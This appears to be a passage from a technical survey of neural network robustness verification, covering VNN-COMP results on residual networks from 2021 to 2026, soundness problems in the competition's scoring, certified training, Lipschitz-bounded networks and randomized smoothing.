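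For this network, if the verifier adds the cut $h_1 - h_2 \le 0.5$ for every copy, the bound drops to $0.5n$ without any splits. But verification is NP-complete, so a verifier probably can't find such cuts quickly for every network. Better cuts, splits and clauses can make many networks much easier to verify, but the worst case probably stays exponential.

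## What the yearly competition shows about residual networks, 2021 to 2026

Most of the results so far come from method developers, who chose the networks, hardware and time limits themselves. VNN-COMP gives a more even comparison because its organizers run every tool on the same problems, on rented machines of equal cost. Its records also show how hard it is to tell whether a claimed proof is correct.

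### Rules and scoring

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related problems. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours. With 200 problems, that is an average of 108 seconds each, which is probably why the ResNet benchmarks allow 100 seconds.

A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". There is no bonus for speed. The organizers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then rank the tools by the sum of these scores. Participants vote on the benchmarks, and those supported by at least half the participants make up the regular track.

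When two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it, and the organizers run the network on it. They have no comparable check for a proof, so a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property.

### From CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet

The residual networks of the 2021 competition classified CIFAR-10 images, and α,β-CROWN proved 58 of 72 properties. In 2022 the α,β-CROWN team contributed larger networks for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). Both benchmarks are still in use, although the CIFAR-100 benchmark now uses only two of its original four networks, both medium-sized.

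The larger of these two CIFAR-100 networks has eight residual blocks, 19 convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and Kaulen and colleagues describe it as almost identical to a standard ResNet-18. The layers are arranged similarly, but the CIFAR-100 networks are smaller, with at most 3.8 million weights compared with about 11.7 million in the ImageNet ResNet-18. The TinyImageNet network also has eight blocks, with 3.6 million weights.

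Each benchmark has 200 problems, one image per problem. The α,β-CROWN team trained the networks with CROWN bounds and then removed every image for which plain CROWN finds a proof, to make the benchmarks harder. On CIFAR-100, they kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that report false proofs.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results presented in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. The table compares them with the 2025 results. Each cell gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples, out of 200 problems.

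| Tool | CIFAR-100, 2025 | CIFAR-100, 2026 | TinyImageNet, 2025 | TinyImageNet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 + 29 | 127 + 33 | 137 + 38 | 139 + 38 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 125 + 33 | not entered | 139 + 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 87 + 25 | 104 + 33 | 116 + 37 | 100 + 36 |
| Bright | not entered | 89 + 33 | not entered | 104 + 36 |
| PyRAT | 61 + 25 | 88 + 31 | 68 + 35 | 75 + 35 |
| CORA | 0 + 10 | none | 0 + 5 | none |
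| SuperSimple | not entered | 0 + 33 | not entered | 0 + 35 |

α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems in 2025 and 80% in 2026. On TinyImageNet it went from 87.5% to 88.5%. (The table leaves out NNV, whose 2025 result on CIFAR-100 needs a separate explanation.)

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a neuron. On CIFAR-100 it found as many counterexamples as the winner but completed no proofs. The tools therefore differ mainly in what they can prove, and proofs on these benchmarks appear to require branch and bound.

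Vibecheck came second overall in its first year, with 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The techniques described in the previous sections are evidently understood well enough that a small team can now rebuild them quickly.

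α,β-CROWN solved 129 CIFAR-100 problems in 2025 and 160 in 2026, but the two sets of problems were different. The organizers of VNN-COMP ask for benchmarks that generate their problems from a random seed, and the number of counterexamples also changed between the years. NeuralSAT offers a rough control because its 2025 and 2026 entries list the same version of the code. In 2026 it solved 25 more problems on CIFAR-100 and 17 fewer on TinyImageNet. If its code was unchanged, much of α,β-CROWN's gain of 31 could have causes other than a better verifier. PyRAT's gain could also be due to hardware, since it ran without a graphics processor in 2025 and with one in 2026. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include benchmarks designed for comparing results across years.

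### What the scores imply for ordinary ResNets

The share of solved problems differs from certified accuracy because the benchmark filters out images that plain CROWN can prove robust. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images correctly and plain CROWN proves 600 of them robust. Only the other 400 could enter the benchmark. A tool that proves half of these would score 50%, although 800 of the 1,000 images would have a proof. The filter therefore makes verifying the competition's networks look harder than it is.

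The training has the opposite effect, and it matters more to anyone with an ordinary ResNet. Certified training leaves branch and bound few neurons to split, but the method can fail completely on networks trained in other ways. The 2026 image classification benchmarks include no ResNet with ordinary training, so the 80% and 88.5% results come from networks prepared for verification. A standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 would very likely do much worse.

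The choice of problems may also favor some tools. The team that built the winning verifier also designed both ResNet benchmarks. It trained the networks using the kind of linear bounds its verifier uses, and kept only images that those bounds alone cannot verify. Most of the strong competitors also use linear bounds, so this probably explains little of the difference between them. It could matter more for CORA, which relies on zonotopes.

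A new benchmark in 2026 gives a better idea of what happens on a whole test set. It uses six convolutional networks that Kaulen trained for certified accuracy. Before selecting any problems, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with 1,000 seconds for each. These are the results for the smaller radius on CIFAR-10 and for TinyImageNet:

| Network | Radius | Correct | Proven | Undecided |
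|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, wider | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the wider network classifies more images correctly, but the verifier proves robustness for fewer of them. The wider network may still be more robust, because its proven and undecided images together make up 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the other network, and nobody knows how many of the undecided images are robust. Even after certified training, a larger network can lose certified accuracy because the verifier runs out of time.

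For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these problems, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. With about six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

### NNV's 190 proofs

In the official 2025 results, NNV won on CIFAR-100, claiming proofs for 190 of the 200 problems and reporting no counterexamples. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, had 100 proofs and was credited with 29 counterexamples. Since 190 and 29 add up to 219, NNV must have claimed proofs for at least 19 problems that also had a credited counterexample, but it received no penalty for any of them.

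Kaulen and colleagues also published a second set of scores, which accepts counterexamples that violate the property to within a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Under this rule, NNV has 19 incorrect results across the 16 regular benchmarks. That number equals the smallest possible overlap on CIFAR-100, so all 19 almost certainly come from that benchmark. The total scores fit this explanation. α,β-CROWN now has 1,600 points, the maximum for 16 benchmarks, so it also came first on CIFAR-100. NNV's total falls by 99 points, nearly all of the 100 it had received on CIFAR-100.

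The likely cause is a method in NNV's entry that gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV normally computes star sets, but for larger networks it can use conformal prediction. In outline, it runs the network on random points from the box and uses the results to estimate a range that will contain the output for most other random points. Adversarial examples usually occupy a tiny part of the box, so random points almost never hit them. A guarantee that covers 99.9% of the box can therefore be correct even when an attacker can find a counterexample in a few steps.

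NNV's developers chose a method for each benchmark according to its size, but their description does not specify which one they used on CIFAR-100. The results suggest conformal prediction, because star sets would not normally yield proofs for images with adversarial examples. Up to 171 of the 190 claims may still be true, but conformal prediction provides a high-probability guarantee rather than a proof.

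In 2026, NNV reported 93 proofs and 12 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, and 80 proofs and 10 counterexamples on TinyImageNet. It received no penalty, and its results no longer conflicted with those of other tools. Its entry still included the probabilistic method, so some of the 93 CIFAR-100 proofs may not be proofs in the strict sense.

The scoring rule that helped NNV in 2025 still applied in 2026. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, another type of image classifier, the newcomer ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed almost all images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT may use a much better method for transformers, or its reported proofs may be wrong in ways that no other tool could demonstrate. It proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, which gives some reason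 to doubt its transformer results.

### VGG-16 on photographs of ordinary size

The competition has one benchmark with ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. Its network is VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier with 138 million weights and no skip connections. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. No tool found a counterexample. These results seem to contradict the claim that verifiers fail at this size.

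The properties are unusual, however, in that each one allows changes only to a chosen set of pixel values, from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. A change to one pixel is far easier to analyze than a change to the whole image. VGG-16 starts with a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 channels, so one pixel can affect at most $9 \times 64 = 576$ of the 3.2 million neurons in that layer. The others keep their exact values, so the verifier needs to store bounds for only a small part of the early network.

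α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems, so it must also have handled perturbations of the whole image. This shows that a well-engineered verifier can solve these problems on a network of this size within the six hours allowed. But the published description gives no perturbation radius, and the radius largely determines how meaningful such a proof is. Eighteen properties are also too few to estimate certified accuracy.

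The competition has no comparable benchmark for a ResNet. The 2026 residual network with the largest input, from Collins Aerospace, takes 1.2 million values. Five tools reported results, all of them counterexamples. Four of these tools found a counterexample for each of the six problems, so none of the properties could be proved.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Checking a counterexample only requires running the network, but in 2025 the organizers found that the result can depend on the hardware. A tool would find an input that violated the property on the machine it ran on, but on the evaluation machine the network's scores were slightly different and the input no longer violated the property.

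The cause is rounding, which varies between processors. The final layer of a ResNet-18 adds 512 products for each class. In single precision, this sum can be off by up to about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ if the absolute values of the products add up to 1. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but earlier layers add their own. If the scores of the true class and a wrong class differ by less than the rounding error, the prediction can depend on the processor.

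A small tolerance seems like a natural remedy, and it was the reason for the second set of scores. It had a large effect on the number of incorrect results in the regular track:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

Each tool has the same number of credited counterexamples in both sets of scores. The official scoring apparently already gave points for counterexamples that held only within the tolerance, but did not use them to refute another tool's proof.

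SobolBox is an extreme case. It samples inputs and searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and its developer states that its claims of proof are unsound. Without the tolerance, it ranked third in credited proofs, ahead of PyRAT and CORA.

Tolerances can also lead two tools to conflicting results that are both correct, as Ladner and colleagues explain. A tolerance relaxes the conditions being checked, so a property can be true as stated and false in its relaxed form. One tool may then prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one.

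The 2026 rules therefore require the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed set. The organizers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment on an ordinary processor. The counterexample earns points if the output violates the property exactly or within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but only an exact violation refutes a claimed proof. These rules make the verdicts reproducible, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the chosen software.

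### Planted counterexamples

A false proof goes unnoticed if no tool can find the counterexample. The competition therefore includes a benchmark based on SoundnessBench, a set of networks in which Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples.

Every property in SoundnessBench was false in the 2025 competition, so any claimed proof was wrong. Subtracting the other benchmarks from the regular-track totals implies that CORA claimed 18 proofs on SoundnessBench and NeuralSAT claimed 12. The official scoring counted all 30 as correct. They became errors only when the organizers applied the tolerance of $10^{-6}$, which is why CORA's errors rise from 2 to 20 and NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17 in the table above. The organizers knew the right answers but did not use them for scoring, and in both years they listed doing so as an idea for the future.

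The 2026 version has 60 problems, some with true properties, and one of its two networks is residual. SuperSimple's gradient attack found none of the counterexamples, which confirms that the designers had hidden them well. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39, n2v (a new Python version of NNV) 14, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. Evidently, a search that splits the problem into cases can find counterexamples that an attack misses.

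α,β-CROWN also received one penalty on this benchmark, its only one in the regular track, and NeuralSAT received eight. The published tables do not distinguish a false proof from a counterexample that failed the check. NeuralSAT had another 86 penalties on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. The largest number, 955, belongs to the newcomer Agate, whose developer traced it to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet no tool received a penalty in 2026, and several independently written programs came to similar totals. This is good evidence against gross errors, but it offers less protection against mistakes that the programs share.

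### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, a weakness that Szász and colleagues exploited with malicious networks. In an ordinary classifier, the risk depends on how far the proven margin is above zero. A lower bound of 0.1 leaves room for many rounding errors of $10^{-5}$, while one of $10^{-7}$ proves the property in exact arithmetic but leaves almost no room for rounding.

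A cautious user could therefore require the bound to exceed a positive threshold. This would help with a network trained in good faith, but it would not stop an attacker, who can design a network to turn a tiny rounding difference into a large change in the scores.

Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic is another source of error. α,β-CROWN works in single or double precision. PyRAT can account for rounding, but in 2026 its developers claimed this only for CPUs, and their competition entry ran on a machine with a GPU. GPUPoly had shown in 2020 that sound rounding is also possible on GPUs.

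### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could output a proof for a much simpler program to check, so that users would not have to trust the verifier itself. Suppose a verifier reports that the one-neuron block $y = x - h$, with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, never reaches 0.5. The proof has two cases. If the neuron is inactive, then $h = 0$ and $x \le 0$, so $y \le 0$. If it is active, then $h = x$, so $y = 0$. Both cases contradict $y \ge 0.5$. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic is correct, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

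In a proof about a large network, each case comes with a list of multipliers that the checker uses to combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. Marabou can already produce such proofs, and the developers of NeuralSAT have also published a method for producing them. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

The main drawback is the size of the proof. For the small CIFAR-10 network on which β-CROWN needed about 208,000 subproblems per property, a proof would have to record about 104,000 closed cases. If 2,000 neurons were unstable and the proof stored one four-byte number for each of them in every case, it would be about 0.8 GB, not counting the evidence for the bounds on the hidden neurons. The checker would also have to repeat much of the arithmetic, probably without the speed of a graphics processor.

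With cutting planes, the same record would shrink to about 10 MB, but a complete proof would have to justify each cut as well.

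## Certificates for larger networks and what they cost, 2018 to 2026

People who can replace a network or change how they use it can get guarantees that a general verifier can't provide for an ordinary ResNet. Certified training produces networks whose computed bounds are tight enough for a proof. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit by design how quickly the class scores can change as the image changes. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image, and can leave the network itself unchanged. Lipschitz bounds and smoothing have both scaled to ImageNet, but every approach lowers accuracy, takes more computing time or gives a weaker guarantee.

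### Training on a provable bound

Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is large when margins are small or negative. If $m_i$ is the lead of the true class $y$ over class $i$, the loss for one image is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

Certified training uses guaranteed lower bounds on the margins in the same loss formula. The result is an upper bound on the loss at every image in the perturbation box, and reducing it moves the weights toward values for which the bounds alone prove robustness.

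Suppose a classifier has three classes. On the original image, the true class leads the other two by 2 and 3, which gives a loss of 0.17. An attack reduces the leads to 1 and 2, and the loss rises to 0.41. Interval bounds guarantee only leads of $-1$ and $0.5$, for a loss of 1.46. The worst loss in the box therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.46. Adversarial training minimizes the lower figure, and interval training minimizes the upper one.

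At the start of training, interval bounds for the full box are far too wide to be useful. The programs therefore begin with ordinary training and then gradually enlarge the box. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains a CIFAR-10 network for 160 passes through the data at a radius of 2/255 and enlarges the box during 80 of them.

Training with tighter bounds has consistently given worse networks than training with looser ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) summarizes two explanations from earlier work. One is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimize. The other is that interval training produces networks with tight interval bounds, while training with other relaxations does not.

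Training a network to be certifiable lowers its accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned pure interval training more thoroughly than earlier researchers had. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classifies 71.4% of the test images correctly and is provably robust on 55.5% at a radius of 2/255. The 110-layer ResNet of 2015 classified about 93.6% correctly, but with no robustness guarantee.

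### Mixing bounds with attacks

Newer methods recover some of this accuracy by combining the interval loss with the loss under attack. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average,

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss in the example is 0.51. CC-IBP, a closely related method, averages the margins before computing the loss, which gives 0.47. The best $\alpha$ depends strongly on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses $\alpha = 0.004$ at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

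SABR computes intervals for a small box instead of the full one. It first runs an attack, then places the small box around the point the attack found, shifting it if needed to stay inside the full box. In De Palma's experiments, the small box has 1% of the full radius when the full radius is 2/255, and 70% when it is 8/255. If the attack has found roughly the worst region, and margins are good there, they are likely to be good elsewhere too.

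Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound any longer. The final certificates are still sound, because a verifier checks the finished network over the full box, but that check becomes harder. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with previously published settings and verified them using only CROWN's fast linear bounds. The MTL-IBP network was correct on 80.0% of the CIFAR-10 images and certified on 50.1%, while the pure interval network was correct on 67.4% and certified on 53.2%. MTL-IBP certifies more images than pure interval training only with branch and bound, which had certified 63.2% for the original MTL-IBP network with the same settings.

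That extra step takes a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing the set of best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They argue that researchers should now aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

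### Learning from a network that resists proof

De Palma uses an adversarially trained network, which is accurate but hard to verify, as a teacher. The student trains with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between its embeddings and the teacher's. The penalty combines the student's embedding under attack with the interval bounds on that embedding, in the same proportion as in the loss.

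The table compares teachers and students with the same architecture. The last column covers only the first 500 test images because verifying the teachers is slow. The other columns cover the whole test set.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Correct | Survives attack | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
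| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | student | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | teacher | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | student | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student survives attacks almost as often as the teacher, but the verifier can prove robustness for over fifty times as many images as it can for the teacher. The TinyImageNet teacher does better than the ten-image test by Mao and colleagues suggests. The penalty on large weights used to train De Palma's teachers may have helped. On ImageNet, the student's certified accuracy is 5.6% on the first 500 images but 14.0% on the full test set, so the first 500 images are not always typical.

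Adding a teacher to CC-IBP training raises standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by 1.8 percentage points and certified accuracy by 0.9. On TinyImageNet the gains are 2.6 and 1.2 points. At 8/255, certified accuracy hardly changes.

Melis and colleagues have the student match the teacher's class probabilities instead of its embeddings, and use intervals only in a separate term of the loss. In a common setup, they report certified accuracy up to 5.4 points higher than with embeddings. De Palma's method was the state of the art only a few months earlier, so the best way to use a teacher is probably not settled.

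### How accurate certified networks are in 2026

These are some of the best published results for certified training with ReLU networks. The rows marked "tuned" come from Kaulen and colleagues, and the others come from De Palma, whose method is CC-Dist.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Correct | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, tuned | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.6% |
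| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, tuned | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR, tuned | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | intervals only, tuned | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.8% | 27.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, tuned | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.2% | 14.0% |

One of the CIFAR-10 networks for the 2026 competition does slightly better at 2/255 on both measures. Differences of less than half a point mean little, because retraining with the same method and a different random seed can change the result by that much.

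Progress at 8/255 has almost stopped. Well-tuned interval training, a method from 2018, certifies practically as many images as any newer method for ReLU networks. Another old method, the hybrid of intervals and one backward substitution, had also been poorly tuned. Kaulen and colleagues raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 54.0% to 59.9% while also improving its ordinary accuracy. Some of the apparent progress since 2020 therefore came from comparing new methods with badly tuned old ones.

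All these figures are probably too high as estimates for new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using results on the test images, as both Kaulen and colleagues and De Palma did. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate CIFAR-10 images instead, the trade-offs at 2/255 were worse for every method.

None of the networks in the table is a ResNet. The standard architecture for certified training is a plain convolutional network with seven layers. In a preliminary comparison of networks with five, seven and nine layers, Kaulen and colleagues got most of their best results from seven-layer networks, especially a wide version. Certified training has therefore not used the deeper networks that residual connections made possible. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, certified accuracy has risen only from 8.7% in 2020 to 14.0%, and the latest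 network took about four days to train and twelve days to verify.

### Limiting how quickly the scores can change

If a classifier's margins can't change quickly, a large margin is itself a proof of robustness. Suppose that each margin changes by at most $L$ times the size of the change to the image. The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, and any larger number is a valid bound on it. If the true class leads every other class by at least $m$, no change smaller than

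$$\frac{m}{L}$$

can alter the prediction. With $m = 1.2$ and $L = 2$, the certified radius is 0.6, because a smaller change can reduce the lead by less than 1.2. For a vector of scores whose Lipschitz constant is $K$, the difference between two scores can change up to $\sqrt2\,K$ times as fast as the image, since one score can fall while the other rises.

Most work on Lipschitz networks measures the change to an image by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values) rather than by the largest change to any single value. Changing one pixel value by 0.5 gives a Euclidean length of 0.5. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 color image by 1/255, or one brightness step, gives a length of about 1.5. A Euclidean radius therefore can't be compared directly with a per-pixel radius, and neither can the certified accuracies at those radii.

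The calculation needs no branch and bound. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this research, a network with a known Lipschitz constant provides a certificate in one forward pass, the same computation as an ordinary prediction. Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training gives no information about its value.

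Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, but this bound is usually far too large. If each of 17 layers can stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the bound for the network is $1.5^{17}$, or about 985, and a margin of 1.2 certifies a radius of only 0.0012. The true constant may be much smaller, because successive layers may stretch most in different directions. Even the true constant reflects the network's fastest change anywhere in the input space, and the network may change much more slowly near a particular photograph.

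### Residual blocks with a known constant

Skip connections make the simple bound looser because it treats the two branches of a block separately, as interval bounds do. In a block $y = x + F(x)$, the skip connection has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the simple bound for the block is 1 plus the constant of $F$. For the one-neuron block $y = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, this bound is 2, but the true constant is 1 because the output has slope 1 for negative $x$ and slope 0 for positive $x$. A chain of eight such blocks also has a constant of 1, but multiplying the simple bounds gives 256.

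In 2023, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues) proposed a network called LiResNet that avoids this problem. Its residual branch is linear, so a block computes

$$y = x + Wx = (I + W)\,x ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the nonlinear function comes afterwards. The training program can bound how much the combined matrix $I + W$ stretches a change, instead of adding separate bounds for the two branches. If $W$ simply multiplies by $-0.5$, the separate bounds add up to 1.5, while the correct constant is 0.5. The block can represent nothing that a single linear layer could not, but the skip connection still makes training easier. LiResNet was the first network of this kind to bring fast, deterministic guarantees to ImageNet.

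Another solution keeps the ReLU inside the block and chooses the weights of the branch so that the whole block has a constant of at most 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, describe one such block, from 2022:

$$y = x - \frac{2}{\|A\|^2}\,A^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax) ,$$

where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches a vector. With a single neuron and $A = 1$, the block becomes $y = x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $-|x|$. Its slope is always 1 or $-1$, so it never enlarges a change, while adding the constants of its branches would give a bound of 3.

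A small Lipschitz constant $L$ does not guarantee a large certified radius. Dividing all the scores by 100 divides $L$ by 100, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. A useful network has to keep classes apart without stretching any direction too much. Orthogonal matrices help because they preserve the length of every vector, as rotations do. A product of orthogonal matrices also preserves length, so multiplying the constants of these layers gives the exact constant of their product instead of a loose upper bound.

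### Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

Until recently, these networks were small. Hu and colleagues report that most had no more than 32 million weights and that enlarging them soon stopped helping. One obstacle was keeping the matrices orthogonal during training. An ordinary training step adds a small correction to a matrix, which generally leaves it no longer orthogonal. Earlier methods therefore computed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights, which added a lot of computation to each step.

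LipNeXt updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation instead of adding a correction. Computing the rotation exactly is slow, but because training steps in large networks are small, the first few terms of a series give a good approximation. The remaining errors would build up, so at the end of each pass through the training data, LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

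Convolutions were the other obstacle. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with stride 1 and wraparound edges preserves lengths only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a filter only shifts the image, possibly with the sign reversed. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one position in each of four directions, leaves the others in place, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

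They used this design to train networks with one to two billion weights on ImageNet, and certified accuracy kept improving as the networks grew. At a Euclidean radius of 1, they report an improvement of up to 8% (presumably percentage points) over earlier Lipschitz networks. The largest deterministic guarantees for photographs thus come from a network designed for certification from the start, which has little in common with a standard ResNet.

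Lipschitz networks can also be useful for per-pixel perturbations. SortNet, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for per-pixel distance, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about five points more than the best ReLU networks in the table above, with a similar ordinary accuracy of 54.8%. At smaller radii, its certified accuracy is well below that of ReLU networks with certified training, at 56.9% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at larger per-pixel radii.

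### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing makes no assumptions about the classifier's layers. It runs the classifier on many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common class. A small change to the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the result when a large majority of copies receive the same class.

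*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the exact radius that follows from the vote. If the top class wins with probability at least $p > \tfrac12$, and all other classes count as one opponent, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) .$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$ when $p = 0.9$ and 1.16 when $p = 0.99$.

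The formula comes from the worst classifier that would produce the same vote. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which an attacker moves the image, with the top class on one side and the opponent on the other. For the top class to win a share $p$ of the votes, the boundary must lie $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the original image. When the image reaches the boundary, half the noisy copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. With any other classifier that gives the top class the same initial share $p$, the top class keeps at least as many votes.

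Smoothing is also closely related to Lipschitz bounds. When the input changes, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ times the Euclidean length of the input change. If we treat $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ as the margin $m$ and set $L = 1/\sigma$, the formula $m/L$ gives the same radius. This Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise level $\sigma$, so it is known even when the original network's constant is unknown or very large.

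Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to compute a lower bound on $p$ with 99.9% confidence. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the bound is only about 0.99993, which gives $R = 3.8\,\sigma$. With 10,000 copies, the maximum is about $3.2\,\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, using ten times as many copies raises the largest possible radius from 1.6 to 1.9.

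More noise can allow larger radii but also hides more of the image. An ordinary ResNet usually handles heavy noise badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In 2019, their ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. This was a striking result at the time for a standard residual architecture on photographs of ordinary size.

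Later work showed that the classifier doesn't need to be retrained. Denoised smoothing, from 2020, puts a second network in front of it to remove most of the noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined an existing classifier with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71% at the same Euclidean radius of 0.5. The classifier was much larger and more accurate than a ResNet-50, so the denoiser doesn't explain the whole gain. Each noisy copy now has to pass through two large networks.

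### What the vote guarantees

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original ResNet. Suppose a ResNet correctly labels 99% of the noisy copies of a dog photograph but labels the original a cat. For $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed classifier labels the photograph a dog with a certified radius of 1.16, even though the ResNet is wrong at the center of that region. The certificate therefore provides no guarantee if the ResNet is deployed alone.

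The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the sample may by chance overstate $p$. At 99.9% confidence, this happens for at most about one image in a thousand. If the estimate is valid, the certificate covers every image within the radius, including any an attacker would choose. NNV's probabilistic verdicts in the competition are weaker in this respect, since they allow exceptions inside the box. A deployed system also has to estimate the smoothed classifier's answer from a finite number of votes, so each prediction has its own small chance of error.

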